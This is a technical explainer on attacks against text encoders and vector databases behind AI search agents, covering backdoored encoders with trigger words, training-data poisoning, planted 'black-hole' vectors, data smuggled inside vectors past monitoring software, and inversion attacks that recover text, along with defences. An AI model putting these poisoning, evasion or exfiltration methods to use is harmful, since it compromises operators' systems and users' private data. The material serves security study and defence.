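A reviewer has to find out who trained the encoder, which version produced the stored vectors, and whether each vector was produced from the text stored with it. Running test queries through the encoder won't reveal behaviour that someone trained it to show only when a particular word is present. Nor will it detect stored vectors that came from a different version of the encoder, or from no encoder at all.

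### How a backdoor gets into an encoder

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. In an encoder, the trigger moves the input's vector towards a destination the attacker has picked, such as the vector of one document. The attacker adds training pairs that label queries containing the trigger as matches for that document. Contrastive training then teaches the encoder to place any text with the trigger near the destination. The attacker also keeps many correctly matched pairs in the training data, so the encoder still handles queries without the trigger normally.

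*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor meant to make an encoder give any input containing a trigger a vector indistinguishable from that of a genuine example of something else. The main examples are images. For instance, a picture with the trigger gets almost the same vector as a picture of a dog, so a classifier built on the encoder labels it a dog. The backdoor still worked after further training by the encoder's users, succeeding close to 100% of the time on most of the six tasks.

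An attacker who can't train the encoder may be able to alter its training data. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used grammar mistakes as the trigger, putting them into some training queries and the passages that answered them. Each passage still answered its query, so a person checking the pairs would have found no false matches, but the encoder learned to match queries containing mistakes with passages containing mistakes. The researchers then added passages with mistakes to a collection of 21 million, where they made up 0.048% of the total. At least one of these passages reached the top five results for 1.5% of correctly written SQuAD questions and 52.2% of those with grammar mistakes.

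The effect was weaker on the other four question sets, down to 8.8%, and ordinary accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the clean encoder's. The main experiment altered a fifth of the training pairs, which an outsider would struggle to do in a carefully curated set. The choice of wrong answers used in training also mattered. On WebQuestions, training with hard negatives alone raised the attack's top-five rate from 12.5% to 59.9%. Long and colleagues explain that hard negatives come mostly from clean text, so training doesn't push passages with mistakes away from queries with mistakes. That encoder was also easier to detect, because it returned the attacker's passages for 14.5% of correctly written questions.

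A backdoored encoder can do damage even if nobody has added anything to the collection. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave an otherwise unaltered search agent a backdoored encoder and left its documents unchanged. The backdoor was meant to steer queries containing the word "author" to an existing page about Pavia Cathedral. They tested two encoders on 1,000 questions from each of two public datasets. The table gives the results for one encoder, E5, on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several pages. F1 measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

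| Encoder and question | F1 of the answer | Cathedral page retrieved at least once | Average searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 59.4 | 0.0% | 2.13 |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 57.0 | 2.6% | 2.22 |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 28.1 | 100.0% | 3.00 |

Across both encoders and both sets, the page appeared in the top three results of every search for 99.8% to 100% of triggered questions, even though the agent kept rewording its queries. This is partly because the system attaches the user's original question to each search, which repeats the trigger. An agent that searched only in its own words might leave out the trigger.

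Xu and colleagues also trained encoders to push useful evidence out of the results. On 90 unaltered questions that happened to contain "author", F1 was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original encoders, so a user can set off such a backdoor by accident. Another version made the agent keep searching. At its strongest, it increased searches by 78% to 88% and the tokens in the agent's final context by 81% to 87%, so an attacker could use it just to run up the owner's bill.

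These are laboratory attacks on encoders that are now several years old. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes backdoor research on embedding models as still at an early stage, in contrast to the large literature on image and text models.

### What a buyer can verify

A buyer can check that the encoder's file is the one its publisher released. Publishers often provide a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. Comparing hashes protects against a tampered copy, and checking the publisher's account protects against a lookalike upload. Neither check helps if the publisher is the attacker. Customers of a hosted encoder have no file to check, so they must rely on the provider's reputation and contract.

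Benchmark scores do little to reveal a backdoor. In the tests that suppressed useful evidence, the backdoor changed F1 on clean questions by at most 1.9 points, and sometimes raised it. Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored encoder further on clean data, both with and without first deleting its smallest weights. Answers to triggered HotpotQA questions still scored 29 to 30 points below answers to clean ones.

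They also tried seven backdoor detectors. Several separated triggered questions from clean ones well, but an attacker can process the encoder before release to weaken the detectors' signals while keeping the backdoor working. Some detectors also need triggered questions among their inputs, and a buyer doesn't know which questions those are. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the encoder is clean.

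Comparing the encoder with a trusted earlier copy is more promising. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) measured how far each prompt's vector moved between the clean and backdoored versions of text encoders inside image generators. Vectors for prompts related to the attacker's target moved noticeably even without the trigger. The cathedral experiment showed a similar effect, as the original encoders never returned the page but the backdoored ones returned it for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions.

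A buyer who has the parent model could run a few thousand ordinary queries through it and the new encoder, then look for any document that only the new encoder returns for many unrelated questions. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes vectors, and a careful attacker might train the encoder to hide this pattern, so the comparison can give reason for suspicion but can't show that an encoder is safe. No test can currently rule out an unknown trigger. For a high-risk agent, it is safer to start from a base model with a known history and do any further training in-house, on data whose origin the team can document.

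### Keeping queries and documents on one version

Retrieval can also fail with an untampered encoder if one version encodes the documents and another encodes the queries. Contrastive training determines where vectors lie relative to each other but not the orientation of the whole set, so two training runs can produce equally good sets of vectors that can't be compared directly.

The earlier two-coordinate example shows this. The query (0.6, 0.8) scored 0.96 with document A at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 with document B at (1, 0). If a new version of the encoder rotates every vector 90 degrees clockwise, the query moves to (0.8, −0.6), A to (0.6, −0.8) and B to (0, −1). The scores are still 0.96 and 0.60, so the new version is as good as the old one. But if the database still holds the old document vectors, the new query scores 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28 with A and 0.80 with B. B now wrongly ranks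 first, and the database reports no error.

Real encoder updates have similar effects. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched documents encoded with version 1.5 of an encoder, first using queries encoded with the same version and then using queries encoded with version 1. For BGE encoders, the two top-ten lists shared only 48% to 64% of their results. For GTE encoders, whose design had changed between versions, the lists shared none.

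The operator should pin the encoder version by recording which version produced each vector and refusing to mix versions in one index. The record should include the encoder file's hash, or the provider's version name for a hosted encoder, along with the chunking rules and any instruction added before the text. Hosted encoders can change without notice. An operator can detect this by storing the vectors of a few dozen fixed sentences, encoding the same sentences again every day and comparing the results.

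After a change of version, the operator has to re-embed everything, preferably into a new index beside the old one so that the system can switch over in one step and switch back if search gets worse. Figures from Li and colleagues suggest that many organisations could afford to do this often, although they call the cost prohibitive for frequent use. Encoding 138 million documents took them more than ten hours on eight H200 processors, and they estimated that the same job would cost about $166 or $1,079 with OpenAI's two current-generation embedding models. Those prices imply documents of only about 60 tokens each, so longer files would cost more, but a company with a million ordinary documents could still afford to re-embed them several times a year.

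### Filters that depend on the old version

Every similarity threshold, including those for cached answers and routing, also depends on the encoder's version. Any text filter that takes vectors as input instead of words depends on it too. After an encoder update, such a filter may keep running and produce high-confidence results that are no more accurate than guesses.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how this might happen. They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the vectors of two Qwen language models, using a balanced set of 10,000 comments. They then disturbed the vectors without changing the classifiers. They scored the classifiers by ROC-AUC, which measures how often a toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless one, across all such pairs. A perfect classifier scores 100% and random guessing averages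 50%.

A disturbance of 0.02 reduced the classifiers' ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifiers made 72% of their errors with a confidence above 0.8. An operator monitoring average confidence would therefore have seen only a modest dip.

The disturbance was larger than the turn of about 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues equate it with, because their formula for random noise applies the 0.02 to each coordinate separately. Over 896 coordinates, the noise has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which turns a vector of length one by about 31 degrees. The result therefore doesn't show that a tiny update breaks a filter. The noise was also artificial, and the researchers say they don't know how large real updates are. They also report that filters are harder to build on instruction-tuned models, but they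 compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a tuned one of 4 billion, so size could explain the difference.

The finding about confidence is more useful in practice, because such a classifier cannot detect that its inputs have changed. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining these filters with every update and checking them against fresh labelled examples. Running a few hundred harmful and harmless texts through the filter before each update takes effect would expose a failure as complete as the one they produced.

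### Why a vector in the middle attracts searches

Pinning assumes that an encoder produced every vector in the database. But most vector databases accept any list of numbers, so anyone with write access can store a vector that no text would produce and attach any text to it. By contrast, an attacker who plants a document has to find wording that the encoder places near the right queries.

The most effective position for such a vector is in the middle of the others. Take 100 vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other. Any two of them lie √2, or about 1.414, apart. Their average has 0.01 times each of them in it, and the squared distance from any one vector to this average is

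1 − 2/100 + 1/100 = 0.99

so the distance is about 0.995. A new vector placed at the average is closer to each of the hundred than any of them is to another, and becomes the nearest neighbour of them all. Cosine similarity gives the same result: each vector scores 0.1 with the average and 0 with every other vector. The tendency of a few points to be the nearest neighbours of very many others is called hubness, and it grows stronger in spaces with many dimensions.

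Li and colleagues prove a general version for vectors scattered in a bell-shaped cloud with covariance matrix Σ. The average squared distance between two such vectors is 2 tr(Σ), where tr(Σ) is the total variance, and the average squared distance from a vector to the centre is about half that. A stored vector can still beat the centre if it happens to lie unusually close to the query. A larger database offers more chances of this, while more directions of variation make each one less likely. Provided that no single direction dominates, the centre wins with probability 1 − δ when, roughly,

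(tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) > log(n/δ)

up to a constant factor. The left side measures how many directions carry substantial variance, and n is the number of stored vectors.

Texts in real collections form separate groups by topic, such as medicine and football, and the centre of the whole collection may be far from both. Within each group, n is small and the inequality is easier to satisfy, so placing one vector at the centre of each group attracts far more searches than placing the same number at the overall centre.

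### The Black-Hole Attack

Li and colleagues named their attack after this empty, attractive middle. They planted vectors amounting to about 1% of a database, without using any of the questions users would ask. The planted vectors took up roughly 30% of the top-ten results when the attack used one overall centre, and roughly 80% when it used one centre per group.

The 80% figure is from the upper end of the detailed results. Across three encoders and four kinds of index, the planted share was 65% to 81% on HotpotQA, but 46% to 59% on Natural Questions and 30% to 58% on the web-search set MS MARCO. The kind of index made little difference. One per cent is also a lot of data, equal to 10,000 new entries in a database of a million. With a tenth as many planted vectors, the share was still 41% on HotpotQA and 15% to 17% on the other two.

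The attack affected answers as well as rankings. In a question-answering system built on a poisoned database, F1 fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, another multi-step reasoning dataset. Giving the reranker more candidates didn't solve the problem.

The researchers considered attackers with four levels of access.

| What the attacker can get | How the planted vectors enter | Planted share of the top ten |
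|---|---|---|
| Every stored vector | The attacker writes to the database | 30% to 81% |
| A tenth of the stored vectors | The attacker writes to the database | 19% to 62% |
| The same encoder and public lists of questions | The attacker writes to the database | Above 30% on 10 of 14 collections, with a maximum of 98% |
| A public dataset with ready-made vectors | The victim downloads the attacker's altered copy | 71% to 76% |

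The third row is the most surprising because the attacker never sees the victim's data. Questions from different sources resemble each other and tend to lie slightly apart from the documents that answer them, so vectors at the centres of public questions can be closer to a new question than any document is. The attack failed on four collections where the questions lay very close to the documents.

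In the first three rows, the attacker needs permission to write vectors, so that permission deserves the closest attention. If the ingestion service accepts only text and computes the vectors itself, an ordinary contributor can't use the attack, although someone with stolen database credentials still can. In the last row, the attacker needs no access to the victim's system. Developers share datasets of texts and vectors so that others don't have to encode the texts themselves, and few users would notice if some vectors didn't match their texts. The simplest protection is to keep only the texts and encode them again.

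### Finding planted vectors

Some defences adjust all the vectors so that no position is the nearest neighbour of so many others. Li and colleagues tested three such methods, and a filter that uses a sample of stored vectors as queries and removes entries that come back unusually often. Before any defence, the planted share on the three collections was 53% to 77%.

| Defence | Planted share of the top ten | Ordinary search accuracy |
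|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65% to 83% | 86% to 90% |
| Centring, then rescaling to length one | 2% to 12% | 59% to 77% |
| noHub, which recomputes all positions | 1% to 47% | 5% to 11% |
| Removing entries that come back too often | 2% to 7% | 95% to 96% |

Z-score normalisation made the attack slightly worse on every collection. Centring works, but it reduces accuracy more than most operators would accept. The filter works best when the attacker uses the victim's vectors, but it is less effective when the attacker uses public questions instead. Against that attack, it reduced the planted share only from 93% to 92% on HotpotQA and from 81% to 68% on Natural Questions. The filter's sample consists of documents, but the planted vectors lie close to those of questions, so the sample seldom retrieves them. Sampling from logged user questions might solve this problem, but the experiment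 used only stored vectors.

A more direct check is to encode a stored text again with the pinned encoder and compare the result with the stored vector. The attacker in these experiments chose the vector first and the text afterwards, so the two would not match. Re-embedding the whole database removes all such vectors, as Li and colleagues note, but detecting them takes much less work. If a share p of the entries is planted, a random sample of m entries contains none of them with probability (1 − p)^m. This probability is about 0.7% for p = 1% and m = 500, and about the same for p = 0.1% and m = 5,000.

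The comparison between stored and recomputed vectors should allow for tiny rounding differences, and the second run needs to use the same chunking and instructions as the original. The comparison can't catch a planted document whose wording produces the stored vector. It will also pass every vector from a backdoored encoder, because the encoder behaves the same way in both runs.

### Hidden data and signed vectors

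Somebody who can alter stored vectors may use them to take information out instead of changing what the agent reads. Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, considers an employee who can add documents to a company's search system and read its backups, but can't copy confidential files because monitoring software scans them. The employee encodes a file's contents as small changes to the stored vectors, then decodes them later from a backup. Software that looks for sensitive text won't find it in a list of decimal numbers. Stolen vectors can also reveal the text they were made from, but data hidden this way can be unrelated to that text.

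Wanger works for a security firm, ThirdKey, and promotes his own remedy in the paper, so his account of the gap in the market calls for some caution. He surveyed the documentation of Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. None had a built-in way to check that stored vectors were unaltered, detect unusual vectors on arrival, or keep a signed record of where vectors came from. The five dedicated databases did have access controls and encrypted connections. The survey covers only built-in controls, and customers can add others around the database.

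A vector can carry less data if search still has to work. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* gives a theoretical ceiling of about 1,920 bytes per vector. In Wanger's experiments, a vector carrying that much no longer resembled the original at all, so searches would fail. Keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original lowers the limit to about 290 bytes, which is still a few hundred megabytes across a million vectors.

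Detection has similar limits. Standard anomaly detectors caught random noise and constant shifts when these moved the vectors noticeably. They missed small rotations completely, but larger rotations, which carry more data, were detectable on real text. With 256 hidden bytes per vector, the better detector reached a ROC-AUC of 86% to 92% after training on 27 clean vectors. With 6,705 clean vectors from a medical collection and a smaller encoder, it reached 83% to 92% on 64 hidden bytes per vector. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade it, but Wanger did not test whether the evading vectors could also carry a message.

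VectorPin signs each vector when the encoder produces it. The embedding service separately hashes the source text and the vector's exact numbers, adds the encoder's name and the time, and signs the whole record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it later. Changing one coordinate changes the vector's hash, so the check fails. The check also reports changed text, an unexpected encoder, and an unknown signing key as separate errors, so an operator can treat a suspected attack differently from a routine mistake.

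Signatures would also stop most of the Black-Hole Attack if the system refuses unsigned vectors, because an attacker with only database credentials couldn't sign new ones. They don't show that a vector was trustworthy when the service signed it. A thief with the private key can sign anything, and the publisher of a poisoned dataset can sign its own poisoned vectors. The employee in Wanger's scenario can write to the ingestion pipeline, so signatures help only if the encoder and the key are in a service that the employee can't alter. An operator also has to include the record's identifier in the signed data, or somebody could copy a valid entry into another collection.

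If a database compresses vectors and returns only approximations, an exact hash check will fail even when nobody has tampered with the vector. Operators of such databases would need to keep the original numbers elsewhere. For a small team whose ingestion service accepts only text, re-encoding a random sample each month is probably a better first step, because it needs no keys and also finds vectors left over from an old version. Signatures are more useful when vectors pass between teams or companies, and the recipient may not have the encoder that made them.

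## Protecting the text behind stored vectors

A signature can show that nobody has altered a vector, but it doesn't prevent inversion, the recovery of text from its vector. Inversion doesn't require an insider to hide data in the vectors, because they already contain information about the text from the encoder.

Inversion matters most where vectors are stored or sent without their text. Many systems store each chunk of text beside its vector, so a thief who copies the record can read the text without inversion. Other systems send only vectors to a hosted database, or leave them in caches, logs and old backups that more people can open. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) warn in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that organisations that keep only vectors to reduce the personal data they hold may still be holding recoverable text.

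### How vec2text reconstructs a sentence

An attacker cannot feasibly recover the text behind a stolen vector by encoding every possible text and looking for a match, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ texts of 32 tokens. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which avoids this exhaustive search and is still the standard attack in this research.

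Vec2text first uses a language model, trained on millions of texts and their vectors, to generate a guess at the text behind a stolen vector. The attacker sends this guess to the encoder and gets its vector back. A second model then takes the guess, its vector, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors, and generates a corrected text. The attacker encodes the corrected text and repeats the correction step.

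In one example, the hidden text described a German painter and glass artist. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and place of birth, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The fourth guess matched the original word for word, with a similarity of 1.00.

The attack needs to re-embed each guess to measure how far it is from the target. After 50 rounds of correction, a version with this feedback recovered 52.0% of test texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for a version without it. The best setting, which also kept several candidate texts at each round, recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly. These inputs were Wikipedia passages, the same kind of text the attack was trained on, and the encoder was GTR-base, an open model from 2021. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 as the encoder, the attack recovered 60.9% exactly.

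In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) reran the published attack and reproduced its main result, recovering 94% of the Wikipedia inputs.

### What later attacks require

Vec2text requires a lot of preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier attacks needed 100,000 to 5 million training samples. Later work has mostly reduced what an attacker needs before starting.

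| Attack | Stolen vectors | Known text-vector pairs | Access to the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | One is enough | Millions, which the attacker can make by querying the encoder | Yes, in training and at every correction |
| vec2vec (2025) | A large set: 1 million in the main experiments | None | None to the original encoder, but free use of a different one |
| ALGEN (2025) | One is enough | One allows partial recovery; about 1,000 give the best results | Yes, as a black box |
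| Zero2Text (2026) | One is enough | None in advance | Yes, as a black box, throughout the attack |
| Embedding Inference Attack (2026) | None | None | Only to the search system's results |

ALGEN trains its text generator on the attacker's own encoder, then uses a small number of text-vector pairs to fit a linear map from the victim's vectors to the attacker's. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no such training. A ready-made language model proposes sentences, the victim's encoder returns their vectors, and the attack fits the map as it goes. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method that reconstructs a text without repeatedly sending guesses to the encoder, so limits on how often someone can query a hosted encoder would not interrupt it.

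*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a method an attacker could use on a stolen database without knowing which encoder produced its vectors. It trains networks to translate the vectors into the space of a familiar encoder. Without matched pairs to learn from, the networks are trained so that translated vectors resemble those the familiar encoder produces, distances between vectors stay the same, and a vector translated there and back returns to its starting point. For translations F₁ and F₂ in opposite directions, the round-trip requirement adds the average of |F₂(F₁(x)) − x|² to the loss. The method works because different encoders arrange the same language in similar patterns.

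The translations were less precise on specialised text. Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one encoder, GTR, to another, GTE, and compared each result with 8,192 genuine GTE vectors. The nearest genuine vector belonged to the right text for 93% of passages from Natural Questions, but only 12% of clinical records. Even on the clinical records, the right vector ranked about 280th on average, compared with about 4,096th by chance. To learn about the text from a translated vector, the attacker still has to run an inversion method on it or compare it with a list of likely topics.

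The last row of the table is a different kind of attack, because it recovers no text. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identify which encoder a search system uses, which many inversion attacks need to know. The attacker sends a question to the system, runs the same question through each candidate encoder on a copy of the documents, and compares the sets of results:

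J = (documents in both sets) / (documents in either set)

If two sets of three documents have two in common, J is 2/4, or 0.5. Any value below 1 rules out that candidate encoder. With 13 encoders and three results per query, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions were each enough to rule out every wrong encoder. Adding a reranker to the system raised that number to 1,860.

This attack requires that the documents are public and that the right encoder is on the attacker's list. A minimum similarity score makes the attack harder but also hurts retrieval. At a threshold of 0.75, only eight of the questions still worked, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular small encoder, found 39% of the relevant passages in its first thousand results instead of 97%. Keeping the encoder's name secret is therefore weak protection, and a risk assessment should assume that an attacker knows it.

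### Recovering short prompts from current encoders

Most evidence on inversion concerns encoders that few new systems would choose. Elaasar and Lopes retrained vec2text for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base as a reference. They tested 800 samples of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the percentage of samples that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

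| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

At the first of these rates, 10,000 leaked vectors of similar short health prompts would yield about 4,700 exact texts, with a margin of roughly 350 either way because the sample had only 800 prompts. The kind of text makes a much larger difference than that margin. The same number of vectors would yield about 2,450 exact texts for general instructions and about 980 for code snippets. Many of the inexact reconstructions would still reveal what the original said, because the reconstructed prose was usually close to it in meaning.

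The ranking of the three encoders is tentative because Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, and they warn that another run or another attack could change the order. GTR-base seems the safest of the three in their tests, yet Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short texts from it. Elaasar and Lopes also allowed at most five corrections and followed a single candidate text, so a more patient attacker would probably recover more from all three encoders. These figures are therefore not a good enough reason to choose GTR-base for privacy.

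Elaasar and Lopes say that their health result should not be generalised to clinical systems. They selected the prompts from a public collection of instructions, not from clinical notes, by searching for words such as "symptom" and "doctor". Many of the prompts may follow a familiar pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which would make them easier to guess. The researchers also did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

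### What happens with longer texts

The same figures can't be applied to long documents either. A prompt of 60 to 80 characters is about 15 to 20 tokens. A 1,000-character chunk, the size used in the code search experiment described earlier, is more than twelve times as long, but the encoder represents it with the same number of coordinates.

The rate of exact recovery falls quickly as texts get longer. On text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. Their reconstructions of the longer texts still contained most of the right words, with an F1 score of 84 out of 100. On news articles at 128 tokens, F1 was 51.5. Seputis and Langerak got only 36.4 on the same news collection, perhaps because the original experiment used a version of the attack that was never released. Even with an F1 of 36.4, a reader might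 be able to tell from the reconstruction what an article was about.

Morris and colleagues did not test text longer than 128 tokens, and a 1,000-character chunk of English has about 250. So the published experiments don't show how much an attacker could recover from the chunks that many RAG systems store. These attacks seem unlikely to recover a whole chunk, but they may still reveal names, subjects and isolated phrases.

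A reconstructed clinical note can identify the patient even if it gets the treatment wrong. Morris and colleagues tested their attack on 32-token extracts from a hospital database's notes, using only extracts that contained a name. The names were invented because the hospital data had none. The attack recovered 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names.

Attackers can also recover text that has no meaning. Seputis and Langerak encoded passwords from an old leak with text-embedding-ada-002 and recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium and 4% of the hard. Their attack was not trained specifically on passwords. A system that indexes mail or code should therefore scan for passwords and access keys and remove them before encoding the text. Removing them does not make search worse, since nobody should be searching for passwords by similarity.

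### Adding noise to vectors

The simplest way to alter a vector is to add a small random number to each coordinate:

stored vector = v + σε

Here ε is random noise from a bell curve and σ sets its size. With σ at 0.01, Morris and colleagues found that search quality fell by about 2%, while the reconstruction's BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and Langerak confirmed the pattern on five collections.

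Noise disrupts vec2text if the attacker can use only an encoder that adds it, because the stolen vector and the vector of each new guess then contain separate noise. The attack subtracts one vector from the other to find the remaining error in the guess, which combines their noise. For 768-coordinate vectors, the noise in each has a typical length of 0.28, and the combined noise has a typical length of 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference between the vectors shrinks until the noise hides it.

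Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, answer this defence by cleaning both vectors first. Their method, DAEI, trains a denoiser without ever seeing a clean vector. It relies on a statistical result, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which gives the denoiser's average error from noisy data alone:

estimated error = |h(y) − y|² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

In this formula, y is the noisy vector, h(y) is the denoiser's output, d is the number of coordinates, and div h(y) measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input. If a denoiser returns its input unchanged, the first term is zero and the divergence is d, so the estimated error is dσ², the same as the amount of noise. To do better, the denoiser has to respond less to random changes without moving the vector too far.

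With noise of σ = 0.01 on GTR-base vectors, an attack adapted only by training on noisy vectors scored 19.2 out of 100 on BLEU. DAEI scored 48.8, compared with 62.5 for vec2text on vectors without noise. On GTE, DAEI raised the score from 12.5 to 31.5. When σ was doubled to 0.02, DAEI still scored 39.7 on GTR-base, and the stronger noise harms search more.

The attack was weak on longer text. On news items averaging about 61 tokens, Wang and colleagues raised the score only from 5.3 to 7.9. Even on clean vectors the attack scored only 10.2, so length limited recovery there more than noise did.

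DAEI assumes that the attacker can query the noisy encoder and measure the noise, which takes about ten repeated queries. Keeping the noisy service private would help less than it seems, because anyone who knows the underlying encoder can run it and add similar noise to build training data.

Operators who do use noise should add it once to each document's vector and keep the result. If they draw fresh noise each time they re-embed, a thief with several backups can average the versions to reduce the noise, and four copies would halve it.

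Rounding the stored vectors is an alternative that also saves space. Seputis and Langerak stored each coordinate in 8 bits. On the argument collection ArguAna, search quality stayed at 0.281 while the reconstruction score fell from 59.1 to 19.0. The protection was much weaker on short questions from Quora, where the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. Their attack was trained on unrounded vectors. An attacker could train on rounded vectors instead, so these reductions may not hold.

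### Secret transformations and encryption

A secret transformation changes every vector but preserves the search rankings. The simplest one multiplies every vector by the same secret number. This does not affect cosine search, but it does not protect the text either, because an attacker can remove the number by dividing each vector by its length. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats secret scaling as equivalent to no defence.

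A secret rotation is harder to undo. If R is the rotation, q a query and d a document, then

(Rq) · (Rd) = q · d

so every score stays the same, as it did in the earlier example of a new encoder version that turned all its vectors by 90 degrees. The database can rank rotated vectors without access to the originals. Vec2text trained on the ordinary encoder would fail, because the stolen vectors point in unfamiliar directions.

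A rotation is vulnerable because it is linear. An attacker who knows the original and rotated versions of 768 independent vectors can solve for the whole rotation of a 768-coordinate space. ALGEN already fits a linear map from known pairs, so in principle it would work even if the attacker didn't know the vectors had been rotated. An attacker could get such pairs by emailing known texts to the agent and later stealing its database. An attacker with no pairs might try vec2vec, which was designed for vectors from an unknown source. If the secret stays in a service that database users can't reach, rotation makes the text harder to recover without making search worse, but it shouldn't replace encryption.

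Ordinary encryption protects copied disks and backups. It doesn't affect search quality, because the database decrypts the vectors before it compares them. For the same reason, it doesn't stop an attacker who has a working database password or controls the running server. The keys should be stored separately from the backups, and the encryption has to cover any text stored beside the vectors.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server multiply and add encrypted coordinates to produce an encrypted similarity score, which only the customer can decrypt. With enough numerical precision, the ranking is unchanged. However, each comparison takes far more computation, so the method suits small, sensitive collections better than a large index that an agent searches at every step.

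Even if a vector is perfectly encrypted, an attacker can recover it from the exact similarity scores a search service returns. Each score gives the attacker one equation, q · d = score, where q is the query vector and d is the document vector. With exact scores for the same document from 768 independent queries, the attacker can solve for all 768 coordinates of d. Returning only the best k results makes this harder, because the document must be among them for each query. Most users don't need the scores, so the service can leave them out.

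### Replacing documents with shadow queries

Feng and colleagues store vectors of queries in place of each document's own vector. A language model reads each document and writes ten short "shadow queries" that the document could answer. The encoder turns these into vectors, which the database stores in random order, and a separate table records which document each one belongs to. The system finds a document when the vector of a user's question is close to the vector of one of that document's shadow queries.

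Their comparison on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, shows how much search quality is lost with each method. nDCG@10 measures search quality, as in the code search results, and ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1, measures word overlap between the reconstruction and the original document.

| What the database stores | Search quality | Word overlap after vec2text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 0.243 | 0.94 |
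| Vectors with noise of 0.001 | 0.242 | 0.85 |
| Vectors with noise of 0.01 | 0.230 | 0.36 |
| Vectors with noise of 0.02 | 0.206 | 0.22 |
| One shadow query per document | 0.174 | 0.27 |
| Ten shadow queries per document | 0.281 | 0.28 |

Ten shadow queries improved search here, but the score fell by 0.075 on ArguAna and by 0.062 on Quora's questions. The method also stores ten vectors per document instead of one, and a language model has to read the entire collection. If an outside company runs that model, the owner is giving it the text that the method is supposed to protect.

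Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. The attacker takes one stolen vector, gathers its nearest neighbours, hoping they belong to the same document, inverts them all and asks a language model to piece the document together. Across ten collections, average word overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.34, with a maximum of 0.45. An attacker who also stole the table linking queries to documents wouldn't have to guess which vectors belong together, so that table should be stored separately from the vectors.

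Measuring leakage by word overlap makes this method look safer than it is, because a shadow query can reveal a secret without repeating the document's wording. One published example asks whether a certain gene reduces the tumour burden in a type of bone marrow cancer, which is the abstract's central finding. In a personnel file, the corresponding query might ask about a named employee's treatment for depression, and an attacker who recovered only that query would learn of the treatment.

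The researchers cut documents to 32 tokens for the attack tests because vec2text could not handle longer ones. Shadow queries still improved search with full-length abstracts, but the researchers did not test privacy at that length. For now, the method is better suited to protecting the wording of documents, such as licensed articles, than to hiding facts about people.

### Separating tenants and checking permission first

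Altering vectors reduces the damage after a theft, while access rules reduce the number of people who can get the vectors or the text. Access rules also stop a much simpler leak, in which an agent retrieves one customer's document and quotes it to another.

A tenant is a customer or department whose data must stay apart from everyone else's. In a shared index, each record has a tenant label and every search must filter on it. A query that omits the filter can return anyone's data. Giving each tenant a separate index prevents this mistake. Separate databases with their own passwords and encryption keys also limit how much data someone can reach with one stolen password.

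Separating tenants' data needn't reduce search quality, since each tenant should find only its own documents. The drawback is mainly having to run many small indexes and store shared documents more than once. An attacker's best option is to bypass the separation, for example by stealing an administrator's password or a backup that contains every tenant's data. The operator also has to separate caches, query logs and any test indexes by tenant.

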